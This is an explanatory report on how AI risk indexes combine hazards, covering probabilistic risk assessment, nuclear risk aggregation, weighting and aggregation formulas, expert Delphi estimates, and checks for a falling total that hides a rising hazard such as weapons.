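The closest equivalent for AI is MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, which plots 24 risks by expected severity and likelihood of significant harm, both estimated by experts. Lines show how far mitigation could move each point. A single point can't show whether a risk always does moderate harm or usually does little and occasionally kills millions, but MIT also displays the experts' probabilities for five levels of severity, from which a reader could draw a rough curve for each risk.

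### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI, step by step

Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Engineers break a possible accident into smaller events, estimate the chance of each, and combine them. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it for AI in April 2025 and built a spreadsheet workbook that takes assessors through the process:

1. They set the scope. They record the system's safeguards and their assumptions, fix a period such as one year or five, and pick one of eleven protocols, which differ in depth.
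2. They go through the system's "aspects" one by one. These are its capabilities, its knowledge of risky subjects, its affordances (such as tools and access to other systems), and the parts of society it could damage. For each, they consider what harm would become possible if that aspect were as strong as it could plausibly get and everything else stayed the same.
3. They write scenarios, working forward from the aspect to a harm and backward from a harm to what could cause it. Some scenarios involve an AI that is good at something dangerous, and others one that fails at something important.
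4. They rate how severe each outcome is, on six levels.
5. They estimate how likely it is, in bands that mostly cover a factor of ten. To do this they multiply the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if they do.
6. The workbook looks up each pair of ratings in a table and returns a risk level from 0 to 9.
7. If several assessors disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and revise. The highest estimate that remains goes into the result, to guard against underestimation.

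The chances in step 5 are conditional on the earlier steps, so the multiplication is valid even if the steps are linked. Deeper protocols add scenarios that combine two aspects, such as hacking knowledge and privileged access to a network.

This is the upper part of the table for step 6. The columns show the lowest number of deaths at each severity level, and the rows show the lowest probability in each band.

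| Chance in the period | 1 | 20 | 700 | 40,000 | 3.5 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

For each group of aspects, the report card takes the highest level of any scenario instead of adding or averaging the levels, because averaging would dilute the worst ones. The overall figure is the highest level anywhere on the card. Wisakanto and colleagues think that reducing an assessment to one system-wide metric loses critical information about how the risks differ, so they also sort the scenarios into six kinds of damage to society, including the breakdown of governance and the failure of critical infrastructure, and show these on a radar chart.

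Taking the maximum rules out offsetting, but it makes the overall figure insensitive. With a period of one year, hazard A from the example starts at level 5 and hazard B at level 4, so the overall figure is 5. After A halves and B grows by 40 percent, the levels are still 5 and 4. The overall figure would not reach 6 until B became a hundred times as likely, at 1 in 1,000, with an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year.

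The figure also doesn't reflect how risks accumulate, so a system with ten scenarios at level 5 gets the same total as a system with one. Wisakanto and colleagues made the bands wide on purpose because they consider precise probabilities for unprecedented events spurious. This is reasonable when deciding whether to release a model, but a company that halved one of its risks might see no change on the card.

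### What modellers agree on and what they can't yet do

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two newer methods and reports on a workshop with 22 experts. The paper comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit, and several other institutes. Its co-authors include developers of each method, who know the weaknesses firsthand.

The first method estimates risk scenario by scenario. Modellers choose representative attacks and estimate how often people attempt them, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. They set a baseline from historical data, and experts then judge how far AI shifts each number, given the models' benchmark results. A computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce an interval for expected yearly damage. SaferAI has applied this method to cyber attacks, using two hacking benchmarks,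 and found that AI increased the risk of some attacks by making new things possible, and of others by allowing more attempts or letting less skilled people take part.

The second method uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables that influence each other, with a probability for each combination of their values. The variables include defences, and the network estimates the chance that a threat crosses a limit at which a regulator would act, for example by ordering an audit. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination, so the network can become complex. A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to new defences.

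Jackson and colleagues don't say which method is better, because the methods suit different questions. The first produces a yearly loss, which an index builder can add directly to the losses from other hazards. The second produces the probability of exceeding a threshold, and adding such probabilities across hazards gives a meaningful total only if the thresholds represent comparable amounts of harm.

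Dependence between the estimated quantities is a problem for both methods. A model with five estimated quantities has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten has forty-five. Most current models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it evade detection. If AI gives each of an attack's five steps a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack works about 3 percent of the time when the steps are independent and 50 percent of the time when they always succeed or fail together.

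Workshop participants also thought that many current methods produce lower bounds, because modellers can cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound is still useful for deciding which safeguard to build first, but much less so for showing that a risk is below some limit, which requires a worst-case estimate.

A promise to cut risk by a percentage can mislead if the estimates are too low by different factors for different hazards. If the true chances of both A and B are twice the estimates, the real total falls from 40 to 38, which is still a 5 percent cut. But if only B is twice as likely as estimated, the real total rises from 30 to 33 while the published total falls from 20 to 19. Uneven errors are likely for AI because cyber security has established lists of attack techniques, while loss of control has no historical cases to learn from.

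Nobody can check these models against outcomes the way insurers check flood models against flood records, because the catastrophes have not happened. Workshop participants suggested partial checks, such as comparing a model's assumptions with trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers, or testing how much the result changes when an uncertain input changes.

They also nearly agreed that the field should keep several different models instead of one. Two models might disagree widely about yearly damage but agree on which of three safeguards would help most, and Jackson and colleagues count that as a good sign. Agreement on rankings wouldn't be enough for a reduction commitment, though, because a 20 percent cut is a claim about amounts.

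### How nuclear regulators add up hazards

Nuclear engineers have worked with such totals for decades. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure by breaking it into smaller events. The usual measure is core damage frequency, the number of accidents per year of operation that analysts expect to damage a reactor's core. Broken pipes, fires and earthquakes are very different, but each can damage the core, so it makes sense to add up the frequency of core damage from each.

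The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses an industry standard that covers core damage and large early releases of radioactive material for both internal and external hazards. But analysts don't estimate all hazards with the same care. The IAEA's *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021) warns that they may model some in great detail with realistic assumptions, and others roughly with deliberately pessimistic ones. Such pessimism, which engineers call conservatism, is a sensible precaution for a single hazard, but it can distort a total across hazards and lead to bad decisions.

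Suppose analysts estimate that a plant would have six core damage events per 100,000 years: one from equipment failures, four from fires and one from earthquakes. Fire seems to be two thirds of the risk, so the operator spends its safety budget on fire safety. But the analysts assumed that any fire destroys everything in the room, and a realistic estimate for fire is one event. When they replace the assumption with a better model, the total falls from six to three, although nothing at the plant has changed. If the risk from equipment failures doubles in the meantime, the published total still falls from six to four, while the real risk has risen from three to four.

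Someone building an AI risk index who has little evidence on loss of control may choose a cautiously high estimate of that risk, and later research may justify a lower one. A company that had promised to reduce the index total would then get credit for the lower estimate as if it had made its models safer.

The NRC has responded mainly by asking for more explanation. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 explains how plant operators can use risk estimates to support changes to their licences. The third revision expanded the discussion of uncertainty, including how to aggregate risk results, according to a Federal Register notice (2018). The revision draws on separate NRC guidance, first published as Drouin, Parry and colleagues' *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), which is meant to help people understand how uncertainties affect an assessment's results.

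The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, has developed a framework for aggregating risks, and the IAEA's publication includes a pilot of it. EPRI (2026), a set of slides on decades of experience with such decisions, lists as a lesson that they are a process and "Not Just About PRA Quantification" (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment). The slides also return to what people mean by "conservatism", which suggests that the debate is not over.

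IAEA safety guidance also says that analysts who want to show that a plant meets a numerical safety goal should include a comprehensive list of hazards and all the ways the plant operates, unless the goal has a narrower scope or other evidence shows that the missing hazards don't threaten compliance. An AI risk total that leaves out loss of control because nobody can estimate it would satisfy this rule only if the goal openly excluded loss of control or someone could show that the risk was small.

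A common unit can be hard to apply even within one nuclear site. Spent fuel sits in pools outside the reactor, where there is no core to damage, so analysts need another definition of a bad outcome. When NRC analysts studied a site with two nearly identical reactors, they also had to allow for shared causes, since one earthquake would shake both. These difficulties arose even though nuclear analysts know a reactor's parts and have long records of how often they fail.

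### The case for and against adding up expected harm

The strongest argument for building an index this way is that it gives a clear meaning to offsetting one risk against another. Nobody can say how many points of exam calibration should make up for a point on a virology test. But if an index counts deaths, letting five fewer from cyber attacks cancel four more from pathogens is a clear claim that critics can dispute. Counting deaths also allows comparisons with other dangers, such as industrial accidents.

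A model with explicit parts can show where the risk comes from. In a discussion of the post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* on the forum LessWrong, one of the modellers argued that asking experts directly for a final figure would lose this information. Such a model also shows where experts disagree.

Deaths are a poor unit for some harms, however. Wisakanto and colleagues match other kinds of damage to their death-based severity levels, and they give Brexit and the Iraq War as reference examples for the level that starts at 40,000 deaths. Many people would reject that equivalence, but anyone who wants to add mass manipulation to a total of deaths has to assume a similar one.

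Some harms don't fit a yearly probability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. A sudden loss would happen on a particular date, so an expert can estimate the chance that it happens next year. In a gradual loss, people might hand over one decision after another, with no single event to assign a probability to.

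The main argument against this method is that its estimates for AI rest largely on expert judgement. Test results show what a model can do, but someone still has to judge how often people will try to use it for harm and how often they will succeed. Even a large panel, such as the 272 experts in Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, can be wrong about events that have never happened. Experts who know both AI and a field such as virology are scarce, so some modellers have begun to ask language models to stand in for the experts. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it is circular, because the systems estimating the danger are of the same kind as those being assessed.

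The resulting uncertainty can be far larger than the promised reduction. Suppose the experts can say only that the yearly chance of hazard B lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. Its expected toll is then between 1 and 100 deaths a year, and a fall in the total from 20 to 19 means very little. Whoever picks the experts also has a lot of influence over the total. If a company replaced its panel with a more optimistic one that put B at 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the total would drop from 20 to 15 without any change to the company's models. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore consider it crucial that assessors have no stake in the result.

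## Choosing weights and the rule for combining categories

Adding up expected deaths determines the trade-off between hazards, but it depends on estimates that are mostly expert judgement. People who build an index from test scores have to set the trade-off themselves by choosing a weight for each category and a formula that combines the categories.

### A weight is an exchange rate

In a weighted average, the total is the sum of each category's score multiplied by its weight, and the weights add up to one. The weights act as exchange rates that set how many points of one hazard make up for a point of another, though people usually read them as measures of importance. If weapons has a weight of 0.4 and cyber attack 0.2, a one-point rise in weapons cancels a two-point fall in cyber attack.

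In the invented example, where higher scores mean more danger, weapons rose from 20 to 50, cyber attack fell from 60 to 20, manipulation fell from 40 to 30, and loss of control stayed at 40. Suppose the evaluator gives weapons the weight w and splits the rest equally among the other three. Their scores add up to 140 in year one and 90 in year two, so the totals are

year one = 20w + (1 − w) × 140/3

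year two = 50w + (1 − w) × 90/3

The total stays the same over the year if w is 5/14 (about 0.36), falls if w is lower, and rises if w is higher.

| Weight on weapons | Points in another category that offset one weapons point | Year one total | Year two total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 40 | 35 |
| 0.36 | 1.67 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33.3 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 28 | 44 |

With a weight of 0.25 on weapons, the company can announce that danger fell by an eighth, but with a weight of 0.7, the same test results mean that it rose by more than half. The weapons score rose by 30 points and the other three categories fell by 50 in all, so the total rises if a weapons point counts for more than 50/30, or about 1.67, points elsewhere.

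The OECD's handbook on composite indicators warns that people often choose weights to express importance, then use them in formulas that treat weights as trade-offs. An expert who says that weapons matter most hasn't said how many points on cyber attack should make up for one point on weapons, and the formula requires that number.

### Four rules and how far they let hazards offset each other

The arithmetic mean is the weighted average used so far. For scores x and weights w, it is

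w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In a weighted sum, points in one category offset points in another at the same rate, whatever the scores. Cutting the cyber attack score from 60 to 50 lowers the total as much as cutting it from 10 to 0.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores, each raised to the power of its weight:

x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

Low scores pull the geometric mean down sharply. The OECD's handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the geometric mean of the first is only 2.14. This is useful when low scores are bad. When low scores are good, as in the invented example, the geometric mean does the opposite of what most people want. A model that scored 100 for danger on three hazards and 0 on the fourth would get a total of 0. An evaluator should instead subtract each danger score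 from 100 and take the geometric mean of the resulting safety scores.

The power mean has an extra number, p, that the builder chooses:

(w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + … + wₙxₙ^p)^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p equals the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Larger values of p give more influence to the highest scores, so on a scale where higher scores mean more danger, the builder would choose p above 1.

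The worst-category rule takes the highest danger score and ignores the rest:

max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The next table applies all four rules to the invented example with equal weights. It converts the geometric mean of the safety scores back to a danger scale so that the results are comparable. The last two columns show how much offsetting each rule allows without changing the total.

| Rule | Year one | Year two | If cyber falls from 60 to 50, weapons can rise from 20 to | If weapons rises from 50 to 60, cyber must fall from 20 to |
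|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 40 | 35 | 30 | 10 |
| Geometric mean (of safety scores) | 41.7 | 36.0 | 36 | 0 |
| Power mean, p = 2 | 42.4 | 36.7 | 38.7 | Impossible |
| Worst category | 60 | 50 | 60 | Impossible |

All four totals fall, as they would under any rule that treats the categories alike. The last column shows why the stricter rules are appealing. Under the power mean, even cutting cyber attack to zero can't make up for a ten-point rise in weapons. Under the worst-category rule, no cut in cyber attack can make up for any rise in weapons, because weapons is already the worst hazard. But the column before that shows that these rules are more lenient about a hazard that starts low. They are strictest about whichever category is worst, which in year one was cyber attack.

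For this reason, switching to a stricter mean does little for someone who worries mainly about weapons. The total stops falling when the weapons weight reaches about 0.36 under the arithmetic mean, and about 0.38 under the geometric mean or the power mean with p = 2. The worst-category rule has no weights of this kind, but it still ranks a 60 on cyber attack as worse than a 50 on weapons. If the evaluator multiplied weapons scores by more than 1.2 before taking the maximum, that total would rise too.

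### What happened when the Human Development Index changed its formula

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines countries' scores for health, education and income. Until 2010 it used an arithmetic mean, so a country could fully make up for poor health with high income. It then switched to a geometric mean, partly to limit this.

The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected to the trade-offs the new formula implied. In a geometric mean, a point is worth more in a category where the country scores low. The poorest countries have very low income scores, so a little extra income raises their index a lot, and extra years of life count for little by comparison. Ravallion calculated that one more year of life expectancy raised the index as much as about half a dollar of extra yearly income per person in Zimbabwe, and as much as almost $9,000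 in the richest countries. A poor country whose health system was collapsing could therefore improve its score with modest economic growth. The low value for a year of life in Zimbabwe followed from the formula, and nobody at the UN had chosen it.

An AI index with a geometric mean would have the same property. Suppose a model has a safety score of 80 on weapons and 20 on cyber attack, with equal weights. Raising the cyber attack score by five points, to 25, would make up for a drop in the weapons score from 80 to 64.

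Mariani (2024) compared formulas on the 2019 Human Development Index and found that the geometric mean gave the ranking closest to those from power means with other values of p. The geometric mean is therefore a sensible compromise for someone who wants a ranking that doesn't depend much on p, but this doesn't address Ravallion's objection, which was about what the index rewards.

### Rules that don't exchange points

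Some statisticians want weights to mean importance and have looked for formulas in which they do. Munda and Nardo (2009), in *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries*, proposed rules of this kind. The OECD's handbook explains the method, which resembles an election in which each category votes:

1. Take two models and compare them category by category. Each category gives its whole weight to the model that does better on it, however small the difference, and splits its weight if they tie.
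2. Do the same for every pair of models.
3. For every possible ranking of the models, add up the votes that agree with it, and choose the ranking with the most support.

The method can also compare one company's results from two different years. In the example, year two gets the votes for cyber attack and manipulation, year one gets the vote for weapons, and the vote for loss of control is split. With equal weights, year two wins by 0.625 to 0.375. Weapons would need a weight of more than 0.4 to reverse the result.

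The method is called non-compensatory because a large gain on one hazard counts no more than a small one, but better scores on most hazards can still outweigh a worse score on weapons. A rise in the weapons score from 20 to 21 counts against a company as much as a rise from 20 to 100. This is a serious weakness when measuring hazards, because the size of the change matters a great deal.

The handbook adds that no category should have more than half the weight, because that category would then decide every comparison by itself. A weight of 0.7 on weapons, for example, would rank models only by their weapons scores. The comparisons can also fail to produce a single ranking. With three models, the first may beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. In the handbook's example with five countries, three of the 120 possible rankings tied for first place.

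The method also gives only an order, so it leaves a company with no total that it could promise to cut.

### Testing how much the choices matter

The handbook divides the building of an index into ten steps:

1. Define what the index measures.
2. Choose the data.
3. Estimate missing values.
4. Study how the indicators relate to each other.
5. Put them on a common scale.
6. Choose the weights and the aggregation rule.
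7. Test how sensitive the results are to these choices.
8. Go back to the data to see what drives the results.
9. Compare the index with other measures.
10. Decide how to present it.

In the seventh step, the builder changes the choices made in the other steps. The handbook recommends varying them all together, using a computer to pick the normalisation method, the weights and the aggregation rule at random in each of many runs. The results show how far each country's rank moves and which choice moves it most.

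The choice of weights and combining rule can change rankings considerably. In the handbook's index of technological achievement, South Korea ranked fifth of 23 countries with equal weights and an arithmetic mean. With the same weights, it ranked sixteenth under a geometric mean and ninth under the non-compensatory method. With an arithmetic mean and weights based on experts' pairwise comparisons of the indicators, it ranked second.

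To run this test on the invented example, a computer can draw the four weights at random, with every set that adds up to one equally likely. The total rises over the year in about 32 percent of draws and falls in the rest. An evaluator who published only the fall from 40 to 35 would leave out that the total rises under about a third of the possible weightings.

### Why a stated weight may not match a category's influence

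The weight a builder assigns to a category may not give it the intended influence on the total. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) measured the influence of components in six indexes, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They used Karl Pearson's correlation ratio, which is roughly the share of the variation in the total that would disappear, on average, if a single component were held fixed. In many cases, this was very different from the component's stated weight.

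One cause is spread, as in EuroSafeAI's manipulation category, where the tests on which companies' scores vary most do most to decide the ranking.

The other cause is correlation. Suppose the scores for cyber attack, loss of control and manipulation rise and fall together from model to model because all three depend on general ability, while the weapons score varies independently because some developers filter dangerous biology out of their training data. If all four scores have the same spread and each has a weight of a quarter, the weapons score accounts for only 10 percent of the variation in the total. It would need a weight of a half to have as much influence as the other three together.

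Paruolo and colleagues also found that builders often can't get the influence they want by changing the weights. For example, if cyber attack and manipulation scores always moved together, no positive weights could make one matter more than the other in a ranking.

These findings mainly concern rankings. If a company promises to lower its own total, a one-point rise in its weapons score still adds exactly w points, where w is the weight on weapons, whatever other companies score. Spread affects such a promise through how far the company can move each category's score. If refusal training can easily lower the cyber score by 30 points but lowers the loss-of-control score by only two, most of the company's reduction will come from cyber attack, even if both categories have the same weight.

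### Where weights for AI hazards could come from

The OECD's handbook describes several ways to set weights, some of which derive them from the data. Principal components analysis, for example, groups indicators that vary together and weights them by how much of the variation they explain. These weights don't reflect how many people a hazard could kill. Another method, "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that make it look best. According to the handbook, one advantage is that governments can't complain about unfair weighting. This method would be a poor idea for AI hazards, because a company that had become more dangerous on weapons and safer on cyber attack would get an index made up mostly of cyber attack.

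Other methods base the weights on people's judgments. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators, and the averages become the weights. The handbook considers this workable for up to about ten or twelve indicators, so four hazard categories would be easy. But it warns that experts may give more points to problems they think politicians have neglected than to those that matter most. It also says that specialists in one indicator shouldn't set the weights, and that ordinary voters should be asked at the top level, where an index might combine economic, social and environmental questions. By that reasoning, virologists could help weight two tests of virology knowledge, but the public would decide how to weight pandemics against mass manipulation.

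In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare indicators in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (one is nine times as important as the other). Their answers can be checked against each other. For example, someone who says weapons matter three times as much as cyber attack, and cyber attack twice as much as manipulation, should say weapons matter six times as much as manipulation.

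Conjoint analysis best fits what a weight means, which is a trade-off between categories. Respondents choose between whole scenarios, and a statistician works out what trade-offs would explain their choices. For an AI index, they could choose whether they would rather live with a model that scores 20 on weapons and 60 on cyber attack, or one that scores 50 on weapons and 20 on cyber attack. But this method takes many respondents and questions, and few members of the public know what 50 points on a weapons test would mean for their safety.

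Weights could also come from estimates of expected loss, if modellers could say how many more deaths a year each extra point in a category implies. Climate treaties similarly use factors to convert other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide equivalents, but those factors rest on physical measurements, and no such factors exist for AI hazards.

### What the Delphi study of 272 experts can supply

The largest recent attempt to have experts compare AI risks is a study by Noetel and many co-authors. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

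The experts considered 24 risks, but each expert estimated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how bad they expected the harm to be over five years. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

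| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

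The scale covers eight other kinds of harm, such as damage to privacy and democratic norms. Its catastrophic level for democracy is global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule.

These are the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming no new safeguards:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
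| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 percent. With pragmatic safeguards, the average estimate for weapons and cyber attacks fell to 12 percent, and no risk fell below 5 percent. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, 27 percent chose weapons and cyber attacks, more than chose any other risk.

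These figures are unsuitable as weights. The average severities of the top five are almost identical, so they would produce nearly equal weights. They are also averages of level numbers, which treats the step from negligible to minor as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm, such as a few dozen deaths, averages 3. A risk with an even chance of negligible harm or catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths, also averages 3, though few people would consider the two risks equally bad.

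The probabilities of catastrophe avoid that problem but have others. Noetel and co-authors acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Different groups of experts rated different risks, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. The intervals are also wide. The estimate for weapons and cyber attacks is 1.6 times the estimate for false information, but the ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.1 if the two values are taken from opposite ends of their intervals. The result of the invented example reverses at a ratio of 1.67.

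The study also can't answer the most important question in the example, because it treats weapons and cyber attacks as a single risk. Some harms in its "dangerous capabilities" category, such as an AI helping someone make a bioweapon, could also belong under weapons and cyber attacks.

Even perfect estimates of how bad each risk is wouldn't be enough to set the weights. A weight represents how much worse things get when a category's score goes up by one point, and a very serious risk may hardly change when a particular test score does. The study does support a rough ordering, with weapons and cyber attacks near the top. That ordering is a reason to doubt an index in which weapons count for less than other hazards, but it isn't enough to decide whether their weight should be 0.3 or 0.7.

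### Ranking severity without numbers

If experts can agree on how to rank categories of harm but not on how much weight to give each one, an index could try to use only the ranking. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) does this with reports of actual or potential harm. It uses 816 annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public database of AI controversies. Each annotation records the category of harm and the group affected, such as workers, users or the general public.

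Someone then ranks the groups by how severe it is when harm reaches them. In the illustrative ranking, artists and content creators are lowest, at 1, and the general public highest, at 9. For each harm category, the researchers plot a curve with the cumulative share of incidents on one axis and the rank, divided by nine, on the other. The area under the curve is the score, called AIH, which lies between 0 and 1. With this ranking it comes to

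AIH = (average rank − ½) / 9

Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2. Physical and psychological harms both scored 0.73, and financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51.

Vei and colleagues argue that the method avoids unjustified numbers because the result stays the same if someone labels the top group 10 instead of 9. The result does stay the same, but only because the formula always replaces the labels with evenly spaced ranks. A category in which every incident has rank 5 therefore gets the same score as one in which half have rank 1 and half have rank 9. If harm at rank 9 is vastly worse than at rank 5, the second category should score higher. The formula gives every step up in severity equal weight, and nobody argued for that choice.

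The ranking also depends on who suffers a harm, so an injury to a worker ranks below an inconvenience to the general public. Vei and colleagues say that users should supply their own order. Swapping neighbouring groups up to five times hardly changed the ranking of the harm categories, but larger changes to the order matter a lot. Across all possible orders, the score for physical harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86.

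Agreement on an order is still useful to someone building a weighted index, because it rules out some sets of weights. Suppose experts agree that weapons deserve at least as much weight as loss of control, loss of control at least as much as cyber attack, and cyber attack at least as much as manipulation. This order doesn't settle whether the total in the invented example rose, because it allows both equal weights and putting all the weight on weapons, which give opposite answers. But the total rises in 93 percent of random draws of weights that follow the order, compared with 32 percent when there is no agreed order. If the experts instead put cyber attack second and loss of control third, the total rises in 66 percent of draws.

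### The dispute over equal weights

According to the OECD's handbook, most composite indexes use equal weights. EuroSafeAI and the Center for AI Safety use them too. Defenders say equal weights are transparent, because anyone can check the total, and hard to manipulate. A builder free to choose weights after seeing the results could set the weapons weight at 0.25 or 0.7 to make a company look better or worse.

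Critics reply that equal weighting is a strong value judgement, even though it doesn't look like one. It implies that a point of help with biological weapons is no worse than a point of help with hacking, which hardly anyone believes. The handbook makes a similar point and adds that equal weights can hide a lack of evidence for the weights.

Defenders of equal weights answer that every other set of weights is also a value judgement, and usually one that is harder to see. Someone who proposes 0.7 for weapons has to explain why it isn't 0.5, and neither the Delphi study nor any other current evidence settles that. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have the right weights, but uncertainty about how much each category should count isn't evidence that they should all count equally.

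Equal weights are easier to manipulate than they seem, because the total depends on how the builder draws the categories. Suppose the evaluator in the example merges cyber attack and manipulation into one category, "misuse by criminals and propagandists", and gives it the average of their scores. The three categories then score 20, 40 and 50 in year one, and 50, 40 and 25 in year two. With equal weights, the total now rises from 36.7 to 38.3, so an improvement becomes a deterioration even though the test results are the same.

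The scale matters just as much. Suppose no model has ever scored above 60 on weapons, and the evaluator stretches that scale so that 60 becomes 100. The weapons scores then become 33.3 and 83.3, and the total is 43.3 in both years.

If an outside body fixes the categories and scales before anyone sees the scores, the builder can't adjust them to suit a company. EuroSafeAI partly did this by taking its categories from the EU's Code of Practice. But the people who wrote the Code then also set the exchange rates between categories, although they were listing the risks that developers must manage, not deciding how much of one should make up for another.

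Equal weights are a reasonable default for a ranking meant to start a discussion. They are much harder to defend in a reduction commitment, because a company can let one hazard grow and offset it by reducing another at the rate the weights set. A builder who keeps equal weights can at least publish the break-even rate next to the total. In the example, readers would see that the reported fall holds only if one point of weapons risk is worth less than 1.67 points of the other hazards, and they could decide whether they believe that.

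## Checking whether a falling total hides a rising hazard

Anyone with the category scores from two dates can check with a little arithmetic whether a fall in the total hides a rise in one hazard. The most important result is the list of categories that got worse, which doesn't depend on the weights.

### Splitting the change in the total

In a weighted average, the change in the total is the sum of the changes in the category scores, each multiplied by its weight:

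change in total = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where w is a category's weight and d is its later score minus its earlier one. Each product is that category's contribution. These are the contributions in the invented example, where higher scores mean more danger and every category has a weight of a quarter:

| Hazard category | Change in score | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | +30 | +7.5 |
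| Cyber attack | −40 | −10 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 |
| Manipulation | −10 | −2.5 |
| **Total** | | **−5** |

The total's net movement is 5 points. Its gross movement, the sum of the contributions without their signs, is 7.5 + 10 + 0 + 2.5 = 20 points. The two would be equal if every category that changed had moved in the same direction. When a total falls, half the difference between gross and net movement is the worsening that improvements elsewhere cancelled. Here that is (20 − 5)/2 = 7.5 points, all from weapons.

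Comparing gross with net movement is a quick way to screen dozens of models, but it can miss a rising hazard. Suppose the weapons score rises by 5 points, the cyber attack score falls by 60, and nothing else changes. The net movement is 13.75 points and the gross movement is 16.25, which are close even though the weapons score rose. The evaluator therefore also has to publish the list of changes.

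Some of the movement is chance. If a model complies with about half of all harmful requests and the evaluator tries 100 of them, the score has a standard error of 5 points. If the evaluator uses fresh requests each year, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7 points. A 30-point rise in weapons is far too large to be chance, but the 10-point fall in manipulation could easily be. Chance also widens the gap between gross and net movement. If four categories are equally noisy and none has really changed, the gross movement is on average twice the net movement.

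Contributions are calculated slightly differently for totals that use other formulas. For a geometric mean of safety scores, they are the weighted changes in the logarithms of the scores, and for a power mean with p = 2, they are the weighted changes in the squares of the scores. A worst-category total can't be split into contributions. In the example, it falls from 60 to 50 because weapons replaces cyber attack as the worst hazard, and readers can learn this only if the evaluator publishes the name of the worst category next to the number.

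The same check is worth repeating inside each category, since a category score is usually an average too. If a model's chemical weapons score fell from 40 to 20 while its biological weapons score rose from 20 to 40, the weapons score would stay at 30. Splitting a category into finer parts can only increase the gross movement or leave it the same. But finer parts have fewer test items, so at some point most of the movement is noise.

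### Why a stricter formula wouldn't catch the shift

All four formulas in the previous section produced a lower total in year two. Trying more formulas would not help, and the proof takes four steps:

1. Sort each year's scores from worst to best. Year one gives 60, 40, 40, 20 and year two gives 50, 40, 30, 20.
2. Compare the lists position by position. The worst score fell from 60 to 50, the next stayed at 40, the next fell from 40 to 30, and the best stayed at 20. No position got worse.
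3. A rule that treats the categories alike gives the same total in whatever order the scores come, so sorting them changes neither year's total.
4. If a rule's total rises whenever any score rises, then it must fall when some scores fall and none rise. The total is therefore lower in year two.

This covers the arithmetic and geometric means, every other power mean and any other formula of this kind. The worst-category rule uses only one score, so step 4 doesn't strictly apply to it, but that score fell from 60 to 50. A rule that used only the best category would give 20 in both years. No rule that treats the categories alike could show a rise.

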